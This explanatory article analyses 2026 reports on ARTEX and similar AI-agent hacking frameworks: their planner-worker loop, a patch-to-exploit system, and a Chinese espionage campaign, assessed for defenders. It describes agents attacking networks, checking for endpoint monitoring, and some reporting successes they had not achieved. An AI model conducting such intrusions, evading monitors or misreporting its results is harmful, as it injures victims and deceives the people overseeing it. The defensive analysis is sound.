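# Machine-speed intrusions in the Mandiant and Google Threat Intelligence Group reports on ARTEX, autumn 2026

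## ARTEX and the reports of October and November 2026

ARTEX is an open-source program that uses AI agents to attack computer networks. A person gives it a target and a goal, and several agents, which are language models that can run other software, try to reach that goal. They plan and carry out the steps of a break-in with ordinary security tools and adapt to the results. Security researchers call such a program an agentic offensive framework. The developer released ARTEX in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which specialists attack an organisation's systems with permission and report the weak points. Attackers were using it by August. At the end of October, two Google security teams, Mandiant and Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), warned of intrusions at machine speed, meaning a pace set by software rather than by a person who has to read, decide and type.

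### The two reports

Mandiant investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffer them. Its staff spent more than 500,000 hours on such investigations in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). GTIG studies attackers across many cases and publishes on their methods. It uses Mandiant's cases, its own research and what Google learns through its language model Gemini, according to the May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google's series on how attackers use AI.

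The two teams' joint post, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), is dated Friday, 30 October 2026, and most of the discussion took place in November. The post has eight authors and is chiefly guidance for defenders. On 16 November, GTIG published a new edition of its series, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". This edition covers the misuse of AI in general, including Gemini, and treats ARTEX as one part of a wider move from asking chatbots for help to running teams of agents.

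The October post and the November update are effectively a single source. The update links back to the post, and two of its four authors, Aurora Blum and David Mainor, also signed the earlier one. The cloud security company Wiz cited both on 23 November, but Wiz also belongs to Google, and McCarthy and Ramati (2026) call GTIG their "internal partners" in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*. Independent confirmation has to come from Google's competitors, people who have looked at the attackers' servers, and law enforcement.

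### The stages of an intrusion

Investigators divide ARTEX intrusions into the same stages as those by human attackers, and the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) gives a typical list. The attacker starts with reconnaissance, finding out from outside the network which machines and services the organisation exposes to the internet and which of them look weak. Initial access is the first foothold in the network, for instance a server with an old flaw or an account whose password has leaked. A restart or a password change can end a foothold, so the attacker tries to make it last, which investigators call persistence.

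The first account or machine an attacker compromises usually cannot reach much. The attacker uses privilege escalation to gain privileged access, which is control of an administrator-level account or system. Internal reconnaissance maps the network from the inside, and lateral movement takes the attacker from the first compromised machine to others in the same network. The attacker then carries out the original goal, which is often to steal data by collecting valuable files or records and copying them out (exfiltration).

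Real cases are less orderly than the list. McCarthy and Ramati tracked one operator across more than a dozen organisations from late October to mid-November 2026, and at one of them the operator broke in by two routes at once. In the first, the operator used stolen credentials for a code-hosting account to reach the victim's private code, moved from there into the cloud environment where that code runs, and stole the passwords and keys stored there. The second route started from a stolen access token inside a running application and ended with administrator control of a cluster of machines. The steps of the two routes do not form a single sequence, and a defender who had closed off one would still have had to deal with the other.

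Several measures of speed are based on these stages. Breakout time runs from initial access to the first lateral movement. Dwell time runs from the start of the intrusion to its discovery. The detection window runs from the attacker's first observable act to the harm the defender wants to prevent, so its length depends on which harm that is. Within this window, defenders must notice the attack, often through an endpoint sensor, which is software that records activity on a computer and can block it (sold as endpoint detection and response, or EDR). They must then contain the attack by cutting off the attacker's access, for example by isolating machines or disabling accounts. The faster the attacker's tempo, measured in commands per hour or time between stages, the less time defenders have to do either.

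### How ARTEX works

An operator installs ARTEX on a server, called the controller, and directs the agents from there through a web interface, called the console. Many operators left the console open to the internet; Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, counted 1,465 such hosts for the scanning company Censys. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the controller calls outside models that the operator chooses. The FBI lists Claude and GPT among the models ARTEX can use, but reports that cheap Chinese models from DeepSeek dominate on the controllers that attackers run. No single AI company can therefore switch ARTEX off by closing accounts.

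Once the operator has entered a target and an objective in plain language, ARTEX works in a loop, which Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains most clearly. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. The framework then writes the results into a shared graph, which links records of the machines found, their weaknesses and the progress so far. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) concerns a Chinese espionage group that ran ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. Cornelißen's German summary of that report, *ARTEX* (2026), adds a main agent that coordinates the planners and workers and shares one graph of facts, findings and goals with them.

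The graph lets the agents combine their findings. Suppose one worker has found an old password in a public file while another has failed to get past a login page. Neither result is worth much alone, but both are recorded in the graph, so in the next round a planner can set a task to try the password on that page. The graph also records failures, so the planner can try another path when one fails. According to CrowdStrike's account, as Cornelißen relays it, the agents tried web applications, cloud accounts, mail and remote-access systems in parallel and changed path when one failed. The planning alone took about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion. Tokens are the word fragments in which models handle text, so this is roughly a billion English words, which makes sense if the planners process the accumulated record again at every turn.

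A fixed script has no such loop. AppSec Santa, a site on security tools, calls the older attack frameworks "playbook executors": the user picks a module and a target, and the module runs as written. If the target differs from what the module was written for, the script fails or moves on to the next line. In October, Wiz saw an attacker use ARTEX against the login systems of software vendors. According to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), a summary of that research, the agent downloaded the application's own code and documentation within minutes of first contact, then targeted internal functions whose names appear only there. When a login page began limiting attempts, the agent moved to another entry point on the same machine. It also replaced blocked network addresses within minutes, but that is weak evidence of adaptation, because an ordinary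 script can rotate addresses. Its use of names from the victim's own code is better evidence. Most of the attempts still failed.

The other comparison is with a human-operated intrusion, in which a person chooses and enters the commands, with or without scripts. A person at a keyboard follows one lead at a time and has to read each result before typing the next command. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* reports a test that gives some idea of the difference. ARTEMIS, a research agent from Stanford University with no relation to ARTEX, worked on the same network as professional testers. It ran up to eight investigations at once, averaging nearly three, and was the only participant still submitting new weaknesses after eight and a half hours of a ten-hour period. ARTEMIS dates from 2025 and had permission to be on the network,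 so its numbers do not carry over to ARTEX. The general advantage does, because an agent framework can pursue several leads at once and does not need to stop overnight.

A human operator is still involved in these intrusions. The FBI describes ARTEX as needing minimal human interaction once the operator has set the objective, but Cornelißen reports that CrowdStrike's logs contain instructions in Chinese, marked as human input, that an operator used to intervene at decision points. Trent (2026), in *ARTEX at Scale*, accordingly describes the campaign as the work of a human operator directing a hierarchy of agents, which seems the safer description. It is also unclear how many stages of an attack the software can complete unaided. Cisco Talos reports that frameworks of this type have automated the full attack chain, yet the same post lists autonomous lateral movement among the developments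 still to come.

The break-in methods are old. IntelFusions notes that Wiz found no new technique in the October attacks on software vendors, and Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) presents the tool as a way for attackers to speed up workflows they already had. ARTEX does not include command-and-control software, which attackers use to keep hold of machines they have taken, and Cisco Talos found operators adding their own. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built its own multi-agent attack system and similarly concluded that the AI sped up the use of well-known mistakes in how people configure cloud services without necessarily creating new openings. Unit 42 ran that system against a sandbox that already contained such mistakes, so the result does not measure how often the attacks would succeed against real networks.

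ARTEX is not the only system to divide its work this way. In March 2026, Wang, Shi and colleagues reviewed the existing systems in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* under the heading "Planner-Executor-Perceptor", where the perceptor is the part that interprets results. They still called fully automated testing a significant research challenge. ARTEX appeared four months later. Attackers have since used several related tools. McCarthy and Ramati list Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike among them, and these related tools are the "Friends" in the title of Google's October post.

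### Release, withdrawal and copies

Attackers were using AI agents before ARTEX existed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a campaign by a group it called GTG-1002 and assessed to be a Chinese state group, which had used the company's coding tool Claude Code against about thirty organisations. The AI did most of the hands-on work, and people stepped in for a handful of decisions. In May 2026 the security company Sysdig documented an intrusion driven by an AI agent. On 8 September GTIG published a case from Mandiant's files, which the October post uses as its starting point. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker built a framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written playbooks, and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. ARTEX's users did not have to build such a framework themselves.

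A developer who publishes as Autumn-27 put ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026, according to Censys data in YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). The FBI says malicious campaigns using ARTEX had begun by August. In September, ARTEX won a contest for attack agents held by the Chinese technology company Baidu. Traces of it turned up in attacks on South Korean banks in late September, and CrowdStrike published *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) on 7 October.

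The next day Autumn-27 withdrew the tool. In a statement dated 8 October, the developer denied any connection with the attacks, repeated that ARTEX was for learning, research and authorised testing, and announced that the project would receive no more updates and become closed source. YAC News points out that outsiders cannot tell whether the developer deleted the code or only hid it, because GitHub shows the same "not found" page in both cases.

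It made little difference to attackers, because GitHub lets any user duplicate a public project with one click, and these duplicates, known as forks, stayed up. Counts of the forks differ widely. IntelFusions, summarising Wiz in October, gives more than 12,000, while McCarthy and Ramati, writing for Wiz a month later, give hundreds. The lower figure is more plausible, since Censys estimates that the project gathered at most 2,000 stars, GitHub's bookmarks, in its first ten weeks. YAC News reports that ReversingLabs, a company that checks software for tampering, sorted 184 samples of the program into 11 families of forks, some under new names and some behind harmless-looking page titles. The FBI and Google both mention a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, but neither names the seller.

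At least one ready-made ARTEX package contained a backdoor, a hidden way in that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. YAC News cites a research note of 6 November on the package from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Users had downloaded the package about 9,000 times, and in early November 62 controllers on the open internet were running it. The alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor. If someone did, data that an operator had stolen with ARTEX could have reached a third party without the operator or the victim knowing.

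So many copies of ARTEX are in circulation that finding it in a network does little to identify the intruder. Microsoft names six groups that have used it, some with the labels Microsoft gives to Chinese and North Korean state actors. Cisco Talos sees mainly criminals after money and groups with links to China. McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating "ARTEX activity" as a single campaign, since many of the operators are unconnected.

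## What Mandiant and Google reported

The October post and the November update both build on GTIG's September report, whose main case dates from before ARTEX was public.

### The October post and the case behind it

Google summarizes its October post in one line as guidance against "a new paradigm of machine-speed intrusions". The introduction begins with recent break-ins using agentic frameworks, which Google calls "highly-automated". That term is more careful than "autonomous" because it allows for a person who sets the goal and occasionally steps in, as the operator did in the intrusion CrowdStrike studied. Google then recalls that in September GTIG saw the more advanced attackers starting to move from basic prompting, in which a person asks a chatbot for code and then runs it, to agentic workflows like the loop in ARTEX.

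The September report, which Google subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", contains the best-documented case, the six-hour theft of credentials with a home-made framework in the second quarter of 2026. According to CyberInsider, the attacker was after money and had compromised an organisation's cloud infrastructure before putting the framework together. SecurityBrief Asia called the result a "mass credential-harvesting campaign", which means collecting passwords and access keys from many victims at once. Agents of this kind scan for targets, deal with errors and collect the credentials. The attacker's part was to choose the goal and write or assemble the instructions.

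Accounts differ on what the six hours cover. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* includes the original break-in and credits it to the agents. CyberInsider credits the break-in to the attacker and counts only the time spent building and launching the campaign, which is the more cautious reading. On either reading, the figure measures how long one attacker took to set up and run an operation against many victims, so it is not comparable to breakout or dwell times, which measure activity inside a single network.

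The agents saved at least as much time in preparing the attack as in carrying it out. Harvesting thousands of credentials in six hours means collecting at least five or six a minute, which an ordinary script can do once it works. The slow part is usually writing the scanner, finding out why it fails on many targets, and repeatedly fixing it. The agents did much of that within the same six hours.

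A second figure is often cited alongside this one. In its November alert, the FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) makes clear that this figure comes from Microsoft's investigation of a Chinese state-linked group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940. Microsoft saw this speed in "multiple instances", but added that most of the group's attempts had failed. Mandiant's six hours and Microsoft's three come from different attackers using different tools, and they measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that attacks got faster between spring and autumn.

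GTIG said in September that a range of state-linked and criminal groups had built AI into their attack frameworks in recent months, according to Cybersecurity Dive. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told reporters that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This is a sensible planning assumption for defenders but a nearly empty finding, because "some capacity" includes asking a chatbot to correct the spelling in a phishing email. But GTIG had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026).

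### The "critical inflection point"

Ten weeks later, in its November update, GTIG changed its assessment, writing that attackers' use of AI "has reached a critical inflection point". *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to 'inflection point,' Google warns* (Geller, 2026) links this to the growing abilities of open-source penetration-testing frameworks. GTIG argues that attackers have moved from prompting a model by hand to deploying teams of agents that carry out several stages of an intrusion at "greater operational velocity".

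An inflection point is literally a place where a curve starts to bend the other way, and finding one takes a series of measurements. GTIG supports the phrase with a set of cases instead. The series has also announced three turning points in about six months. In May, Google described a shift from early experiments to the "industrial-scale application" of AI models by attackers. September's subtitle described a move from prompting to autonomy, and November's describes a threshold. Each of these may be fair, but together they are a reason to pay less attention to the label and more to what attackers did in November's cases that they had not done in September's.

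The update names five open-source frameworks: ARTEX, Cairn, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI. Some attackers have also experimented with their own harnesses, the software that lets a model run tools. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) gives the fullest account, and reports that these tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics according to how the target responds. That they are reported to exploit simple vulnerabilities fits Wiz and Microsoft's finding that ARTEX mostly speeds up methods attackers already had. It also means that an organisation with few simple weaknesses has less to fear from the present generation of tools than the headlines suggest.

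The users are criminals who want money and suspected Chinese espionage groups. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) describes the same mix of state-linked groups and cybercriminals. GTIG also found evidence that one group linked to China was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage. A private framework would appeal to spies because defenders would have to catch it in use before they could study it, whereas anyone can download ARTEX, run it in a laboratory and learn what its traffic looks like.

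### Cairn, PentAGI and the old methods

GTIG's example of a framework in a live intrusion is an attack on the US aerospace sector in which the attacker used Cairn, a multi-agent framework like ARTEX. The press accounts differ slightly on its size. Geller describes a campaign against organisations in the sector, Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack on a single American organisation, and Riley reports one intrusion. Riley adds that attackers in such cases use the frameworks to automate "discrete steps" of a break-in. The Cairn case is good evidence that attackers use these tools in sensitive networks, but it reveals little about the speed of the intrusion because none of the three accounts gives a time for any stage. It also does not establish that the agents ran the intrusion from start to finish.

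The PentAGI case concerns reconnaissance, an earlier stage. Between late August and early October, another attacker used a customised platform built on PentAGI to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities. Software has done such scans at machine speed for decades, so using agents for them is a smaller change than it sounds. But an ordinary scanner produces a long list of possible weaknesses, many of them false, and a person has to decide which are worth trying. If agents do that sorting, the attacker can cover more organisations without hiring more people.

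GTIG plays down the novelty of the methods. "The mechanics of the intrusions remain the same," Google wrote in a passage that Markovic quotes, giving stolen credentials and systems without the latest patches as examples. The new difficulty for defenders is the speed and scale at which the frameworks can exploit these known weaknesses. The risk from a forgotten server with an old flaw used to depend on somebody finding it and having time to attack it, so an organisation could have many such servers for years without harm. Cheap agents that check everything remove some of that protection, even though any competent defender would recognise each individual attack.

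The statement applies to intrusions with agentic frameworks, but not to everything in the update. Shaw (2026), in *Google Threat Intelligence Group spots 404 Media abuse of agentic tools*, a short and rather garbled second-hand summary, mentions espionage groups that change the settings of AI coding assistants so that the assistant installs a backdoor on the programmer's machine. That route into a company did not exist before programmers had such assistants. Shaw also lists "LLMJacking", in which criminals make money from access to other people's AI models. This is somewhat relevant to the frameworks because planning an intrusion can take more than a billion tokens, and stolen access would lower the cost.

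### The exploit_agent server

The case that GTIG treats as the threshold involves a system called exploit_agent, not ARTEX. This system uses software patches as a guide to attack.

When a vendor patches a security flaw, anyone who compares the old and new versions of the code can see which lines changed and often work out what the flaw was. That is enough to write an exploit, code that uses the flaw, and try it on every customer who has not yet installed the patch. Flaws at this stage are called n-days, as opposed to zero-days, which attackers exploit before the vendor knows about them. Comparing patches is an old practice, but it used to take a skilled person hours or days, which gave customers time to update.

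GTIG found exploit_agent on a staging server that the operator had left exposed to the internet. Attackers use staging servers to store tools and stolen data. The system connected several agents to leading commercial models and to models running on local machines. It continually compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, looked for the flaw that the change revealed, drafted an exploit and ran it without needing a person's approval.

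The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords, exploring a network from the inside and installing webshells. A webshell is a small program that an intruder leaves on a web server to send it commands later. One script removed webshells left by rival attackers. An operator needs such a script only if others have already broken into some of the targets, which suggests that many of the targets were easy to break into.

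It is uncertain who ran the system, and GTIG names no group or state. The attribution to Russian speakers rests on comments in the code. One comment in the configuration file labels a set of API keys, the passwords that let a program use a commercial model, as for the "exploit_agent pilot". Another is an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". That sounds very much like an AI coding assistant addressing its user, and if an assistant did write the file, the comments show little more than the language the user was chatting in. Data about the victims suggested that the operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

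Otto quotes Google as saying that attackers had managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation", with no person taking part. Otto's article opens with a broader claim, that AI ran a cyberattack from end to end with no human involved at any stage. The quotation does not support this, because discovery and exploitation take an attacker only as far as initial access. Scripts for later stages were on the server, but their presence does not show whether an agent or a person started them. Markovic and Riley keep to the narrower claim, that the machine turns a new patch into an attack without help, and theirs is the more reliable version.

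The evidence for even the narrower claim is incomplete. The stolen data proves that the operator had broken in somewhere, but password guessing could have produced it just as well as the agents' exploits. The press accounts give neither the number of victims for each method nor the success rate of the drafted exploits. The word "pilot" in the configuration file also suggests an early-stage experiment. "For the first time" refers only to what GTIG has seen, so the operator might have been running the system before September without GTIG noticing.

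Despite those reservations, this is the most important finding in the update, since no person had to choose the target flaw or start the attack. It also fits GTIG's expectation that attackers may get more out of language models by pointing them at n-days, because a patched flaw can be found by comparing the code before and after the patch. Looking for a zero-day means searching a whole program that may not contain one.

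Riley gives the example of PaperCut, a company whose software manages office printers. In late August, attackers were chaining two PaperCut flaws together and exploiting them as zero-days. Within a day of the public disclosure, security researchers, including the company Huntress, had used language models to build working exploits. Four days after disclosure, attackers launched a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, probably using exploits built with language models. The monitoring company GreyNoise, which tracked the campaign, found that in one case the attackers went from a foothold to domain administrator, the account that controls a whole Windows network, within minutes. In this account, defenders were the first to build exploits with AI after the disclosure, but they could use the head start only to warn people. An organisation that takes a week to test and install patches would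 not have finished before the campaign began.

### Zero-day counts and exploits that do not work

Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a separate GTIG analysis published on 30 September, reports that attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August 2026. The average for 2025 was 8 a month, and Otto gives 11 a month for the earlier part of 2026. Disclosures of new flaws and exploits for them nearly doubled between January and August, according to Markovic.

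The August figure covers a single month, so it could be due to chance, though this would be unlikely if zero-days came to light independently. At an average of 11 a month, 22 or more would then occur in about one month in 440. But zero-days are not independent, because attackers chain them, as they did with PaperCut, and one busy group can add several to the count. A month like August is therefore more likely than that calculation suggests. A few more months of data would settle whether the increase was chance.

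It is harder to say what caused the rise. According to Google's summary of the analysis, AI is "measurably changing" the pace at which people find and exploit flaws. But the count includes only zero-days that someone caught attackers using, so it goes up both when attackers find more flaws and when defenders get better at noticing, and AI helps with both. The rise certainly doesn't measure the effect of ARTEX or similar frameworks, although ARTEX came out on 26 July, shortly before August. GTIG describes these frameworks as exploiting simple vulnerabilities, and exploit_agent works from patches, so by definition it produces n-days.

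GTIG cautions that not every supposed exploit works. On 21 October, vendors patched two flaws in PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and within days hundreds of supposed exploits for them had appeared. Most did not work, and GTIG thinks AI probably wrote them. In a remark Markovic quotes, GTIG counts these "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't" as another burden on defenders, who have to test each one to find out whether the danger is real.

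The PHP episode shows at best how fast people can publish, though Otto presents it as an example of the speed AI gives attackers. Large numbers of broken exploits are also a nuisance to an attacker who downloads them by hand. But a system like exploit_agent runs each draft automatically, so a failure costs a few cents of model time and leaves a line in the victim's logs. The poor quality of AI-written exploits is therefore less reassuring than it might seem, though it would help to know how many drafts such a system needs for each one that works.

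### Trading stealth for velocity

The failed attempts leave traces. GTIG writes that at this stage the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", and that the marks they leave in network traffic and code make them easier to catch. Riley attributes these traces to unrestricted autonomous execution, meaning that the agents run whatever seems useful, without restriction.

Every command risks discovery, so a careful human intruder who wants to stay in a network for months looks at a few well-chosen files, copies the habits of the real administrators and waits. An agent told to reach a goal has no such reason to hold back unless its operator gives it one. It tries several routes at once, repeats what failed with small changes and collects far more information than it needs. In one observation in the FBI's alert, the agents listed more than 110,000 entries in a victim's directory of users and machines.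 People also do this with standard tools, but they usually know it can set off an alarm.

The FBI agrees with GTIG that ARTEX is noisy, and adds that its speed leaves defenders little time for a coordinated response. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the alert credits the statement to two earlier reports by others. One of these must be Microsoft's, since the alert also cites it for the three-hour figure. The FBI evidently finds the assessment credible, but the alert does not present it as the FBI's own measurement.

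DiMolfetta (2026), in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, reports a less comforting view from Amazon executives, who say that attackers can move quickly and blend in even though the tools leave recognisable traces. Both judgments can be right, because they may apply to different stages of an intrusion. Hundreds of odd requests to a web server stand out, but an agent that logs in with a valid password looks much like the employee who owns it, at least for the first few minutes, which are the ones that matter in a fast intrusion. Some agents also check for monitoring. The FBI lists a case in which they identified which machines had an endpoint sensor.

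Another reason to be cautious about the stealth judgment is that it covers only intrusions somebody noticed. If a few operators have already made their agents quieter, their cases are the least likely to reach GTIG. The exploit_agent operator was discovered because of a carelessly exposed server, not because the agents were noisy. GTIG expects less human involvement and more stealth and sophistication as the frameworks and models improve, so the claim that these tools are easy to catch will probably become outdated sooner than anything else in the update.

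### How the findings were selected, and who sells the remedy

According to CyberInsider, GTIG's material comes from Mandiant's investigations, Google's tracking of particular attackers, and activity detected by the defences on Google's own platforms. These sources are good for establishing what happened in a given case, because an investigator with a victim's logs or the contents of an attacker's server can reconstruct an intrusion in a way that no survey could. Even combined, however, they are not a representative sample of all intrusions.

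Mandiant sees organisations that discovered a break-in, or were told of one, and then paid for help. It seldom investigates attacks that failed at the login page. Since Microsoft found that most of Storm-0940's attempts failed, Mandiant's casework is likely to make the frameworks look more successful than they are. Google can see how people use Gemini, but the attackers who run ARTEX mostly use cheap DeepSeek models, which Google cannot observe in the same way.

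Mandiant has not published the share of its investigations that involved an agentic offensive framework, so readers cannot tell how common cases like Cairn are. The *M-Trends* report would be the natural place for that figure, but the 2026 edition covers 2025, before ARTEX. Its foreword lists other uses of AI: personalised phishing, malware that queries a language model while it runs, and attempts to copy the workings of commercial models. The next edition could be the first to give a proportion. Until then, the update supports the statement that several unconnected attackers use these frameworks, but the word "increasingly" rests on GTIG's professional impression.

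Google also stands to gain if customers believe that attacks have become too fast for people to handle. A box above the byline on the October post invites readers to contact Mandiant's consultants, and one on the November update offers a demonstration of Google's threat intelligence product. On the same day as the update, Google published a companion piece, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which presents the findings together with Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini to defend against such attacks. Shaw reports that Google promises "response at machine speed", describing the remedy in the same words as the threat.

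Google's commercial interest is a reason to distrust the emphatic language more than the cases. Google would take a serious risk by inventing an intrusion or a server, since competitors such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft study the same attackers and would gladly point it out. Commercial interest is more likely to have influenced phrases like "new paradigm" and "critical inflection point". The update also reports that the methods are old, the tools are noisy and most of the new PHP exploits do not work. A company that only wanted to frighten its customers would hardly volunteer these findings, so they need the least discounting.

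## Evidence from the attackers' own servers

A victim's logs record only its own part of an attack, such as requests to its login pages and commands run on its machines. They don't contain the list of other targets or the reason the attacker chose this one, and investigators often can't tell from them whether a person or a program picked the next command. An ARTEX controller can hold all of this information, because the operator and the agents both work through it and it keeps a transcript of their exchanges. If the operator leaves the controller open to the internet, an investigator can see the attack from the attacker's side, as GTIG did with the exploit_agent server.

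Language models write much of the transcripts from the attackers' servers, and they sometimes report successes they have not had. Anthropic saw this in the campaign it described in November 2025, when its model claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. An agent's claim to have taken over a server therefore needs checking against other evidence, such as the victim's logs or the stolen data. Exposed controllers also belong to operators who made a mistake, so they may not show how more careful operators work.

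### Vapor Panda's controller

CrowdStrike published the fullest study of such a server on 29 October 2026, the day before Google's first post. The study concerns Vapor Panda, CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group that it first identified in February 2021. The group overlaps with one that the security company Trend Micro calls Earth Estries, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). CrowdStrike had not seen the group use AI tools before.

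On 17 October CrowdStrike's threat hunters began to see attacks from a single ARTEX controller, and over the next 11 days these reached organisations in at least 14 countries. The campaign as a whole targeted more than 200 organisations, or about 18 new ones a day. CrowdStrike recovered attack tools, files of targets and agent transcripts from the controller. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), a close summary of the findings, adds that the controller exposed its contents only intermittently. The recovered material may therefore have gaps.

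The targets are typical for a spy service and include foreign ministries on several continents, the presidency and prime minister's office of a European country, and telephone companies in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines. One engagement (a task the operator gives the agents) covered 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear power.

CrowdStrike confirmed post-exploitation activity (actions taken after breaking in) at nine organisations, where the group installed a backdoor called BLOODALCHEMY and explored the network. It also saw attacks on credentials at 12 or more other organisations, mainly password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few likely passwords on many accounts. These attacks are only attempts to get in, so the organisations targeted do not count as break-in victims without further evidence.

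CrowdStrike describes the intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries as extensive, and also lists an interior ministry in the Middle East as compromised. Bot Mutiny points out that no government or victim had confirmed any of this by early November. That is normal for espionage, but it means the account of the campaign depends on CrowdStrike's word alone. CrowdStrike was well placed to check, though, because its threat hunters watch customers' networks as well as attackers' servers. For some of the nine organisations, they could probably compare the transcript with what happened on the victim's machines.

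### Commands and tokens

The best-known number from the campaign comes from an interview with Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers. He said that with ARTEX "we could see it exceed 1,500 commands an hour" (Kapko, 2026, *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*). A rate of 1,500 an hour is one command every 2.4 seconds. Meyers said an attacker at a keyboard manages about 40 an hour.

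The phrase "could see it exceed" describes a peak, and Kapko's article gives no average. The article also mentions requests "as often as every 10 seconds", or at most 360 an hour. The two figures are compatible if several agents were working at once or one request set off several commands, but the article does not explain how they relate.

It matters more whether Meyers was counting commands in one intrusion or in everything the controller did. In the article's next quotation, Meyers talks about spreading the activity across 200 targets. If 1,500 commands an hour were the total for the whole campaign, each target would receive seven or eight an hour on average, fewer than a person working on that target alone would send. If the figure applies to a single network, its defenders face a new command every couple of seconds.

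Another of Meyers's figures supports the single-network reading. SiliconANGLE quotes Meyers as saying that an agent used by a different group, Vault Panda, ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes while CrowdStrike watched, or about 19 a minute. The description sounds like one intrusion, which makes a rate above a thousand an hour plausible for agents in a single network. However, both numbers come from Meyers at CrowdStrike.

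CrowdStrike also measured the planning agents' input, which came to 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion. If a planner read 100,000 tokens of accumulated notes for each decision, the planners would have made 14,000 decisions, or roughly one every 68 seconds over all 11 days. The 100,000 figure is only a guess at a typical size.

The planning would also have cost little, about $420 at 30 US cents per million input tokens, which is roughly what DeepSeek charged in late 2025. That figure excludes the worker agents' tokens, and CrowdStrike infers far higher consumption across the whole operation. Even so, an espionage service that can pay a salary can afford such an operation, which supports Meyers's remark that a campaign like this costs the attackers very little.

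### What the operator decided and what the agents did

The transcripts from Vapor Panda's controller label the operator's instructions and time-stamp them in Chinese time, so CrowdStrike could separate them from the agents' own plans. A victim's logs would not allow this, because a command looks the same on the victim's machine whether the operator or an agent chose it.

The operator chose the organisations and the objectives. According to Bot Mutiny, the operator's orders during the intrusions included writing webshells and extracting the passwords of domain administrators. These orders specified the next result but not the method. The operator also favoured machines without an endpoint sensor.

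At a pharmaceutical company, the agents worked out how to combine two weaknesses to get from a web application into the cloud environment behind it, and from there they gained an administrator account for the whole enterprise. Zorz (2026) writes in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* that a person picks the targets and sets the goals, and the language model selects which commands to run.

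In an intrusion at a Greek government body, the operator also supplied material the agents did not have. The operator gave the agent a file exported from the organisation's mail server in 2022, which contained authentication keys that the organisation had apparently not changed since. The agent used these keys to pose as an administrator and read people's mailboxes. In one user's sent mail it found settings for remote access, which it combined with another key from the operator to reach the internal network. The operator described that key as coming from a leak in May 2024.

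This case is an impressive example of what agents can do with old material, since a person would take a long time to search mailboxes for something useful. But the operator supplied the decisive item, the file from 2022. A criminal who downloads ARTEX without an archive of stolen keys would have had to get into that mail server some other way. The software's speed explains only part of Vapor Panda's results, and the rest comes from years of ordinary espionage.

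The accounts of the study don't give the total number of human instructions. The ratio of commands to instructions would be the best available measure of how autonomous the campaign was. One person could run dozens of intrusions at once if each needed only a handful of instructions, but only a few if each needed an instruction every few minutes. CrowdStrike calls the campaign a step "from single intrusions to multiple simultaneous engagements directed by a human operator". It also writes that agents let a small team pursue more targets, so one person may not have done all the directing.

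Zorz describes a second campaign, in which the attackers and their AI agent divided the work differently. The security company Kaspersky studied attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America by Chinese-speaking operators using CyberStrikeAI, another of the frameworks on Google's list. The attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they installed the agent's software on the victim's machine, the agent secured lasting access and surveyed the machine within two minutes. A few days later, it moved to other machines and copied out a database in less than an hour.

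Getting from installing the agent to controlling the administrator accounts took three to four days, and most of that time was apparently spent waiting. The attackers tended to restart their server during business hours. In this campaign, the software determined how fast each stage ran, but people still decided when the next one began.

### Nine organisations or 140

Kapko's article opens with the claim that Vapor Panda had "already compromised about 140 sensitive targets in 11 days". That is about fifteen times the nine organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed post-exploitation activity. The larger number has been widely repeated because it is in the headline.

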